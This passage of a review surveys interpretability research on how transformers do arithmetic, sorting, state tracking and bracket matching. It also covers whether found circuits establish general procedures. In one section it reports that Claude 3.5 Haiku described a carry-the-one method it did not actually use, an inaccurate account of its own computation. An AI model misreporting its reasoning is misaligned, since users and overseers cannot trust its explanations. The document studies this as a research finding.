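The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way, but their standard was fairly loose. A neuron matched a rule covering 1,000 prompts if at least 600 of those prompts were among the 1,000 that affected the neuron most. A neuron could also match several rules, and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

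One neuron in layer 24 promotes answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. The table combines it with three other rules of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues describe, to show how such rules could solve 226 − 68. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Answer | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
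|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Many answers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all four. Without the tens-place rule, 158 would tie with 168. In a real model, many more neurons contribute, with varying strength.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the model depends on such rules. In one, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. A partial drop makes sense if other rules still support the right answer. In the other, they disabled neurons belonging to the rules that applied to a particular sum. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons belonging to rules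 that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, even in copies saved early in training.

These tests show that the neurons matter for the sums their labels predict. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that they also mostly keep their type when the same sum appears in words or code. But the labels can leave part of the computation unexplained. To respond to 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, a neuron needs at least a rough estimate of that result, and calling the neuron a memorised rule doesn't explain where the estimate comes from.

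The account explains errors less well. With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the incorrect ones, although Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that too few rules applied. Those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support than in the correct cases, which suggests that the rules are present but sometimes too weak. The difference was small, and it can't be used to predict which sums will fail, whereas Lakretz and colleagues were able to predict failures on nested sentences.

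On the same range of numbers, GPT-J got only 23% of additions right and Pythia-6.9B 30%. For these models, the bag of heuristics describes how they answer the minority of additions they get right. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models combine many memorised rules, rather than using a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They say that studying models that give each digit its own token might lead to a different conclusion.

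### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They asked the models to add numbers from 0 to 99, with an instruction or introduction added to each prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

They found that these models represent a number by its position on a line, which tracks its size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 56 are in the same place because both end in 6, but the line and the circle with period 100 separate them.

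To test whether GPT-J uses this code, the researchers replaced its internal activity for a number with the nearest point on the helix. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied all the activity for that number. Fitting a helix to the numbers in random order didn't work, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helix codes for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix code for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as a Clock-like method, and take the helix code for a + b as strong evidence that all three models use such a method.

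That evidence shows how the models store the sum, but not how they compute it. The Pizza method also ends with a position for a + b on a circle, so finding that position doesn't prove that a model used the Clock. The researchers suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate this step. The representation of the sum explains less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour, and they suggest that this model uses additional methods. On three of five other tasks, including division, the helix captured less of the relevant information than a general-purpose summary of the same activity that assumed no shape.

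GPT-J's errors fit this account well. Its wrong numerical answers were ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. The researchers trace these errors to the final step, where many neurons promote answers in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so the strongest wrong answers are ten away from the correct one. Forgotten carries, as when someone adds 36 and 59 and gets 85, do not appear to be the cause, because answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

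A bag of heuristics could produce the same errors if its remainder rules were reliable but its range rules were not. The errors are evidence that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size separately, which is consistent with both accounts.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarise the result as three parallel calculations that together give 95. One estimates the sum at about 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5.

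When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method: add the ones, carry the one, then add the tens. Their trace of its computation had shown no such sequence. Claude could describe a general procedure without having used it, like the models that explained how to compare decimals and then compared them wrongly. The trace covered only an answer given directly, so Claude might still follow the school method when it writes out each step.

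### The same neurons for numbers and months

More recent work connects the neurons that look like heuristics with the circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It represents months on a circle of twelve, but it does not find the answer by going round that circle, as the Clock would.

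The researchers showed this by copying the relevant activity from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, which the model then tended to answer with 14. The model often gave the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the tests that used such questions, the copied activity still produced the right sum, which is 30 for the October example. Like the bracket models that Rai and colleagues studied, the model could contain the information it needed and still fail at a later step.

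Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The same neurons, or subsets of them, also handle months, weekdays and hours.

Each of the 28 neurons responds in a pattern that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. One of them multiplies a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 by a signal for added hours that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On its own, it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but it works together with the other neurons of period 5. Each contributes an arrow on the same circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum's remainder after division by 5. For 18 + 4, the combined arrow points to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2.

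This is good evidence that neurons that seem to follow unrelated rules can be parts of one calculation. It also suggests how the model could do the multiplication the Clock requires, because each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two signals. For ordinary addition, however, the researchers found no neurons that kept the two numbers neatly in separate signals.

The account covers one model and sums of numbers up to 100. When only the 28 neurons remained, the model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with longer periods. They also didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February.

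### When partial rules amount to a procedure

Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one with each last digit. If one group of neurons narrows a sum to between 88 and 97 and another indicates that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95, though neither group determines it alone. Remainders after division by 2 and 5 can replace the last digit because together they determine it. For example, an odd number divisible by 5 always ends in 5.

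The school method also consists of partial rules. It uses a hundred memorised facts about pairs of digits, none of them about 36 or 59, and a rule for carrying. It works for numbers of any length because the same facts and carrying rule apply to every column. Finding memorised rules inside a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks a general procedure, because that depends on how the rules are combined.

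The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the idea to all computation in neural networks. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from training data, and proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. On this view, even planning or search would consist of heuristics. The post also suggests, with less confidence, that learning and combining enough of them could lead to artificial general intelligence.

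The post's author raises the main objection, which is that almost anything can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on how many are used. The author replies that the hypothesis makes a more testable claim, that people will be able to understand the pieces. That may be true, but it doesn't help distinguish a general procedure from a bounded heuristic, because the post counts any arithmetic operation as a heuristic. That would include the Clock's multiplications and every step of the school method.

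Another objection in the post is that simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will find more of them even in networks that contain both. The choice of mathematical tools can also skew what researchers find. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, which seemed to use every frequency at once, with no readable method, when analyzed with frequencies suited to addition. Using frequencies suited to multiplication revealed a few clear ones and showed that the networks converted multiplication into addition.

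The conversion works like logarithms. Modulo 7, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. A network that uses this method can look like a jumble of unrelated parts until someone finds the right description. Conversely, researchers who look for periodic patterns may give them too much weight. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that one of their four periods showed up clearly when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, and they relied on interventions to show that it mattered.

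Beckmann and Queloz are more worried about the mixture of mechanisms in a model, because weaker ones can drown out a sound one. They regard the modular addition circuit as a grasp of a general principle, but describe language models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel. Finding a sound mechanism in a language model therefore doesn't justify much trust in the model. This is a good reason not to infer reliability from a circuit, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has a procedure, since the modular network also adds up the results of five circles, none of which is very reliable alone.

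One way to decide whether a set of rules amounts to a procedure is to check it for gaps. Suppose a model estimates that a sum is between 88 and 97 when the correct answer is 99. The last-digit rule then selects 89 instead. The method is exact only if the range is right for every sum. Llama3-8B's 3% error rate on addition could come from gaps in its ranges or from noise in a complete set of rules. Researchers could distinguish the two by mapping the ranges, predicting which sums fall into gaps, and checking whether the errors occur there.

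The rules would also have to extend to longer numbers. A model with separate neurons for each range of ten needs 100 ranges for sums below 1,000 and 100,000 for sums below a million. Like the bracket table, this method grows much faster than the length of the inputs. With circles, each further digit needs only one more circle, much as each further level of nesting needs one more slot in a stack. For example, once the last two digits are known, a circle with period 1,000 only has to distinguish ten possible answers, spaced 100 apart.

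No experiment described here shows a language model extending its method this way. The tests used numbers up to 99, 100 or 300, all single tokens. The method may not extend automatically even to three digits, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's code for numbers changes abruptly at 100. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from month questions into addition prompts, the model often promoted 114 as well as 14, apparently because the month questions had never required a hundreds digit. The evidence supports a well-organised method for short numbers, but not yet a general procedure for addition.

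Numbers that span several tokens would be a better test. The model would have to match up the corresponding parts of the two numbers and carry from one pair of parts to the next. Because it writes the leading digits first, it would also have to compute any carry into them before writing the lower digits. Researchers could check whether the neurons that add single-token numbers also add each pair of parts, and whether the same mechanism handles carries between the first and second parts and between the second and third.

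## Training experiments that produce both kinds of solution

A researcher who looks inside a finished language model sees one solution and can only guess what else the same training might have produced. Training experiments on small tasks can show the alternatives. The researcher trains many networks on a task with a known answer, groups them by what happens inside them, and tests each group on inputs that are longer, deeper or of a different kind. Often the networks differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples. In that case, if one group handles the new inputs and another doesn't, the difference must come from what the networks learned, not from the task or the architecture.

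In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. A counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string passed both rules, like `(())`, or failed both, like `(()))`, so the two rules fitted the training strings equally well. The test strings, such as `))((`, passed the counting rule but failed the nesting rule.

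Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training type. On the test strings, one group of networks accepted almost everything, as the counting rule would, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule would. A few one-layer networks classified the test strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for strings of the training type, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either the counting or the nesting rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

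The researchers could predict which rule a network would follow from its attention on ordinary strings. If a head singled out the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, the network usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But ablating such heads showed that some made the network less likely to follow that rule. The effects of ablation on ordinary strings were also only weakly related to its effects on the test strings. So a component can be a good sign of which solution a network has learned without implementing that solution, and ablation on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to what a component does on unfamiliar ones.

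### Two ways to sort a list

Counting and nesting both apply to strings of any length, so the bracket experiment doesn't show how input size affects a solution. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of whole numbers, usually 16 different ones. The network wrote the numbers out from smallest to largest, so at each step it had to find the next larger one. Given 90, 3, 41 and 40, for example, it should write 41 after 40. This task needs only one of the two attention layers.

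The trained networks sorted 16 numbers perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and others got almost no list right. The researchers call the first kind "single-stage" and the second "two-stage". On lists longer than those in training, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed.

If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, the gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, about 2 for 128 and exactly 1 for 256, so longer lists are more crowded. A single-stage network attends mostly to the correct next number but also to several slightly larger ones, and its MLPs then seem to choose among these candidates. That choice becomes harder as the candidates get closer together and more numerous.

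If small gaps are the problem, a single-stage network should also fail on a short list that has only small gaps. The researchers tested this with shuffled lists of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116. Two-stage networks could sort them, but single-stage networks couldn't, even at the training length. With N = 256, only about two random lists in 10^23 would consist of 16 consecutive numbers, and each network saw about 250 million lists in training. A network could therefore fail on every such list and still appear to have perfect accuracy on random lists. A tester who knew to try consecutive numbers could have found the weakness without using any long lists.

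In two-stage networks, the first attention layer handles most of the small gaps, and the second handles the larger ones. In most of these networks, removing the second layer did no harm when the next number was only 1 larger. The researchers also forced each layer to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the network then wrote that number. Redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the answer. Redirecting the first layer's direct path to the output had almost no effect when the gap was 20 or more.

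At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. If the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second attends mainly to numbers between those two, so it has to compare only a few numbers instead of ranking the whole list. At the training length, the second layer attended most strongly to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

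Even so, the two-stage solution is not a general procedure for sorting. It generalizes across list lengths, up to a maximum, but not across gap sizes. Every network the researchers tested could handle gaps up to some size and then failed abruptly, although two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps. The largest gap a network could handle shrank as the training lists got longer, because large gaps became rarer in training. The networks could also process only a fixed set of numbers, so no list could be longer than that set.

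Small differences in the starting weights determined which solution a network learned. When both layers started with random weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26% of the networks became two-stage. That share rose to 100% when the second layer's typical size was raised to 0.013, and fell to zero when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. The researchers suggest that a layer with larger starting weights develops useful structure sooner, so a first layer that starts with larger weights may solve the task before the second contributes.

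When the networks only had to find the smallest number in a list, the advantage of using both layers reversed, and single-stage networks did better on long lists. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in a list of 16 but common in a much longer one. Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Suppose the minimum has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of the next smallest number has score a₂. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if a₁ − a₂ > log n. The required margin is 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred. The researchers think the extra layer may help with such fine distinctions, but crowding near the minimum matters more as lists grow.

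The simpler solution is therefore not always the more general one, at least if "simpler" means using fewer layers. A better predictor of generality is whether the inputs a solution fails on become more common as inputs grow. The sorting result also depends on the network's design. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, they found single-stage networks that sorted long lists well, and even one-layer networks succeeded. Either a second layer or a second head can be enough to handle crowded lists.

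### Keeping track of a shuffle

Both sorting solutions find one number at a time. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes networks that had to combine up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, giving the current order after each one. The paper writes a rearrangement as a string of digits that gives each object's new position. For example, 231 moves the object in first place to second, the one in second to third, and the one in third to first. The table follows four rearrangements starting from the order ABC.

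| Step | Effect | Order afterwards | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | swaps first and second | BAC | odd |
| 132 | swaps second and third | BCA | odd |
| 321 | swaps first and third | ACB | odd |
| 231 | moves each object one place on, last to first | BAC | even |

A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. 231 is even because it takes two.

Li, Guo and Andreas found that the networks used one of two methods. The first is pairwise composition, the tree method from the theory of shortcuts. In the sequence 213, 132, 321, 231, the first two rearrangements combine into 312 and the last two into 132. Combining 312 with 132 then gives 213, which turns ABC into BAC. Each layer can double the number of steps combined into a single rearrangement.

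In the other method, the network first works out whether the whole sequence is odd or even. The example contains three odd steps, so the result must be odd, which leaves only BAC, ACB and CBA. The network then works out which of these is correct by a process similar to pairwise composition. The researchers call the odd-or-even step a heuristic. It doesn't determine the answer by itself, but it is exact for sequences of any length.

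Several tests distinguished the two methods, and they agreed about which networks used which.

| Test | Pairwise composition | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for odd or even | fails, or succeeds only at the last layer | succeeds from an early layer |
| Early attention heads | no preference for odd steps | some attend mainly to odd steps |
| Sequences of increasing length | order and parity go wrong at the same length | order goes wrong before parity |
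| Course of training | order and parity improve together | parity improves first |

The researchers also used activation patching. They changed the first step of a sequence, then copied in activity from the original run at every position up to a certain point. In both kinds of network, restoring the original answer required copying a much longer stretch at each successive layer, as expected if every layer combines longer runs of steps. In the parity-first networks, copying part of the sequence at the middle layers could restore some of the answer but leave its parity wrong, because those networks had already computed the parity and passed it on.

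Networks that used pairwise composition generally did better on longer sequences, but both kinds failed soon after the training length. The main model, Pythia-160M, has twelve layers, which is enough in principle for pairwise composition to cover 4,096 steps, so a lack of layers can't explain a failure just beyond 100 steps. These networks seem to have learned a general way of organising the work without learning to apply it at every length. Li, Guo and Andreas warn that their tests can rule methods out but can't prove that a network follows the idealised version of either method.

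As with sorting, the researchers could influence which method the networks learned. Networks that first learned to report only whether a sequence was odd or even later used the parity-first method. Randomly initialised networks that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned pairwise composition.

### Training examples beyond a network's capacity

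Training examples that are too hard for a network may also push it towards a heuristic. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The network has to decide whether a path connects each pair of points.

One correct method triples its reach with each layer. In a chain A–B–C–D, each point starts with a list of itself and its direct neighbours. A's list contains A and B, and C's contains B, C and D. Because the two lists share B, A attends to C and copies C's list, which adds D, three links away, to A's list. In the next layer, the same operation reaches nine links. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle every graph whose diameter, the longest shortest path between connected points, is at most 3^L, and that no such network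 with non-negative weights can handle every graph beyond that limit.

This method applies the same rule in every layer and never refers to the size of the graph. Like the construction that crosses out one level of brackets per layer, it is a general procedure limited by the number of layers.

A much cruder rule is to predict that two points are connected if both have many links. This often works on random graphs but fails on two separate clusters in which every point links to every other point in its own cluster. In a preliminary experiment, two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs and almost always wrong on two such clusters. They also failed on two separate chains of ten points each, even though the longest path in those chains has nine links, which is within the capacity of two layers.

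The researchers trace the failure to training graphs with paths too long for the tripling method. The method misses connections between points that far apart, but counting links often detects them, so training on these graphs strengthens the counting rule. Training on graphs within the network's capacity weakens the counting rule, because the tripling method already finds every connected pair and the counting rule only adds errors where points are not connected.

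The predicted effect appeared in one-layer networks, whose capacity is a diameter of three. Ye and colleagues limited the diameter of the training graphs and then tested the networks on pairs of chains. The networks did best with a limit of three, which matched their capacity, and performed reasonably well on both shorter and longer chains. With a limit of four, they did poorly on both. With a limit of two, they handled the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones, which were within their capacity but unlike anything in training.

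A few graphs beyond that limit did little harm. The remedy also worked for a standard two-layer transformer, which solved the chains after training only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine. So if a network fails on paths it has enough layers to follow, much harder examples in its training data may have caused it to learn a heuristic.

### Nested sentences in the training data

Harder examples can have the opposite effect when a network is able to learn the rule that explains them. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" This answer fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule of English, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

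The rules give different results when a clause separates the subject noun from its verb (center embedding), as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Qin and colleagues left all such sentences out of the question examples. But some training sets included a second task, copying statements, and those statements could contain center embedding.

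None of the 50 networks trained from different random seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the copying task had no center-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements to copy were center-embedded. The researchers argue that nearby words are often enough to predict right-branching sentences, but not center-embedded ones. So copying appears to have taught the networks a way of representing sentences that they also used for questions.

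A second task, changing past-tense verbs to present tense, gave similar results. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most networks tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. As the share rose to half, most networks learned to make the verb agree with its subject.

Mixed training data often made the outcome unpredictable. All the networks got ordinary questions right throughout, but in some runs accuracy on the test sentences rose and fell repeatedly during training. Runs that stabilised ended near 0% or 100%, meaning the network had learned one rule or the other. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between rules that different parts of the data support.

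What the networks learned also depended on the variety of sentence structures in the center-embedded copying data. With fewer than five different structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures similar to those they had seen. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures and reliably produced the hierarchical rule with 50 or more. A network trained on little variety can therefore follow the correct rule on familiar structures without having learned it in general.

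These experiments distinguish a linear rule from a hierarchical one, but they don't show whether a hierarchical rule has a depth limit. A network with separate hierarchical rules for one and two nested clauses would pass the question test, because the test sentences don't need deep nesting.

### A transformer built to work at any depth

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer to handle the depth of nested expressions. It applies one layer repeatedly, and each pass evaluates the innermost brackets. For example, ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) becomes (1 and 1) after one pass and 1 after the next. The network stops when no brackets remain, so an expression of depth d takes d passes.

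The researchers first set the weights by hand and proved that the resulting network is correct at every depth. They then trained the same design from random weights on expressions of depth one and two. The tasks were true-or-false logic, arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, and operations on short lists, such as finding the largest number. The version for logic has only 280 weights. Of the 30 training runs, 28 reached a solution. The trained networks got every test expression right at depths 3 to 30, including some with more than 40,000 tokens.

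More conventional transformers that also repeat one layer did far worse. Those that had learned the training depths scored 50 to 61% on logic at depth three (guessing gives 50%) and 10 to 23% on arithmetic (guessing gives 10%). Only one run in five had learned the training depths for arithmetic, so the arithmetic comparison includes very few networks.

This is unusually strong evidence for a general procedure in a trained transformer. The same rule runs on every pass, it doesn't refer to any particular depth, and more passes extend its range without further training. Part of the solution is a lookup table for single operations such as "1 or 0", just as the school method of addition relies on memorised sums of two digits. The proof covers the hand-set weights. The trained networks learned exactly the same way of counting brackets, though their attention weights often differed from the hand-set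 ones.

But the designers built most of the method into the architecture. It has a mechanism that finds the deepest brackets, confines attention to one innermost expression at a time and leaves the rest unchanged, so training only had to find the right settings. The design also needs every expression to be fully bracketed, so it can't find the clauses in an ordinary sentence. Ito and colleagues say it doesn't directly support long addition with carrying either. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure from shallow examples when its architecture strongly favours one.

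### Recovering a rule withheld from training

All these networks were trained on the basic operations they needed. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a standard two-layer transformer could work out one missing from its training data. The task was to predict a row of zeros and ones that changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells.

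Gray never trained the network directly on the answer for one of these patterns. If the missing pattern is 101, the correct answer is 0, because it contains two ones. The three most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1. A method that copies the answer from similar cases will therefore get 101 wrong, and Gray proves this for several standard methods.

The training data still contained indirect evidence. The network predicted several steps in a row, so a wrong value for 101 caused errors at later steps, and training did correct the network there. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 networks had recovered the missing entry. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 succeeded. In two successful networks that Gray analysed closely, the learned function matched the odd-or-even rule exactly.

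In another version of the task, with a more complicated rule, success depended heavily on the training signal. Gray withheld eight of the 32 patterns. All ten networks succeeded when each predicted probability fed into the next step, which let training trace later errors back to their cause. Only one in ten succeeded when Gray first rounded the predictions to 0 or 1, and none did when the network predicted only a single step.

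The experiment shows that transformers can give answers unlike those they have seen, but not that they learn procedures for inputs of any size. Either a table with eight correct entries or a general rule for odd and even would pass the main test. Networks can also find a consistent but wrong alternative, as happened in some runs with two of the eight patterns.

### From small tasks to language models

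Few of these experiments could be repeated on a large language model, because researchers would need many versions that differ only in their random seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most developers don't release such versions, and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions. It adds that existing models are not a representative sample, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes.

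Small networks may also make solutions seem more varied than they are. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports four settings in which separately trained transformers that computed the same function shared a compact mechanism, though their weights differed. Gatmiry and colleagues cite an argument that some apparently different solutions to modular addition, such as the Clock and the Pizza, may be versions of the same algorithm. But the two sorting solutions can't be versions of the same algorithm, because they give different answers for the same lists.

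The networks in the work on shuffled objects are the closest to ordinary language models, since many were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn pairwise composition if they were pretrained and the parity-first method if they weren't. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, with or without pretraining. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either method to keep track of a situation described in words.

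Text also differs from the training data in these experiments by containing many tasks at once. Qin and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks. A large model might learn both a general procedure and a bounded heuristic for the same problem and combine them. The models that Rai and colleagues studied did something similar when closing brackets, combining reliable and unreliable parts.

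Ordinary text includes many problems that a language model can't solve in a single pass, such as long calculations printed without their intermediate steps. If such problems have the same effect here as in the graph experiments, the model could learn heuristics that also worsen its answers to shorter problems. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical language models on text with and without such problems, then comparing their answers to problems that both models have enough layers to solve.

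## What a circuit found on a sample of inputs can establish

Researchers who study a large language model can rarely train fifty copies of it and compare them. They usually have one network, a circuit they found in it and a few hundred or thousand test inputs. When they conclude from these that the network has learned a general procedure, the reasoning tends to go like this:

1. On a sample of inputs, the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
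2. On that sample, the circuit's parts do what the steps of procedure A require.
3. Procedure A is correct for every input of this kind.
4. The network has therefore learned procedure A.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that restoring a circuit's activity on 1,000 randomly chosen arithmetic problems consistently made the correct answer more likely. It concludes that the circuit is "a general algorithm applied to all inputs" and not a lookup table for some of them. But a lookup table that covered every problem in the sampled range would have passed the same test.

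### A circuit tested only to depth two

Suppose a network predicts closing brackets, and researchers test it on strings with at most two brackets open at once. They find that it stores the outer open bracket in slot 1 and the inner one in slot 2. An attention head then reads the innermost open bracket, and an MLP turns it into the matching closing bracket. This circuit reproduces every answer in the sample, so the researchers report that the head reads the top of a stack.

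At least two rules for the head fit these results. The head might read the last occupied slot, however many slots there are, or it might read slot 2 if that is occupied and slot 1 otherwise. Suppose the network also has a slot 3, which shallow strings never fill.

| Input | Bracket read by "last occupied slot" | Bracket read by "slot 2, otherwise slot 1" |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | round | round |
| `([` | square | square |
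| `([` with slot 2 copied from `({` | curly | curly |
| `([{` | curly | square |

The first three rows are the kinds of evidence the researchers collected, and the two rules agree on all of them. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are true under either rule. Step 3 is a fact about stacks and would hold even if the network contained nothing like one. To reach step 4, the researchers also need to assume that the circuit's parts keep doing the same thing at untested depths.

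A bigger sample doesn't support that assumption if it comes from the same range. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 random strings, its error rate on strings of that kind is probably below 0.3%. Deeper strings are a different population, so that bound doesn't apply to them. Testing at depth three would rule out the two-slot rule, but not a similar rule with three slots.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) proposes a suitable standard for general claims. The network's representations and operations must correspond to those of the target process on every admissible input, and they must do so "by construction over the whole domain" rather than because training matched them on part of it. For brackets, this means adding or removing a bracket changes the network's record correctly at every depth. Recording a network's activity on a sample can't establish this, but a proof from the weights can,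 as Ito and colleagues showed for weights they set by hand.

### Many explanations for one small network

Testing a network on every possible input may still leave several explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on XOR, which gives 1 if its two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, so there are only four cases to test. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits.

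They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the algorithms' intermediate results. One algorithm computes XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and the other as "only the first is 1, or only the second is". A match was perfect if changing the neurons affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

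The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

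These totals are higher than the number of distinct methods, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. The XOR algorithms are also all correct on all four inputs, so none of them is a bounded heuristic. If every explanation that survives the tests is a general procedure, researchers can conclude that the network has learned a general procedure, even if they don't know which one. They can't conclude this if even one bounded explanation, like the two-slot rule, also survives. Researchers who want to claim that a network has learned a general procedure should therefore look for bounded explanations that pass the same tests, even if they can't find a unique explanation.

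Méloux and colleagues note that several valid explanations may be acceptable if people only need them to predict or control a network. This works as long as the explanations make the same predictions, but the two bracket rules' predictions differ once the nesting reaches depth three.

### Explanations for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks. In one experiment, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could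 partly read this from the model, although it had learned nothing about reviews.

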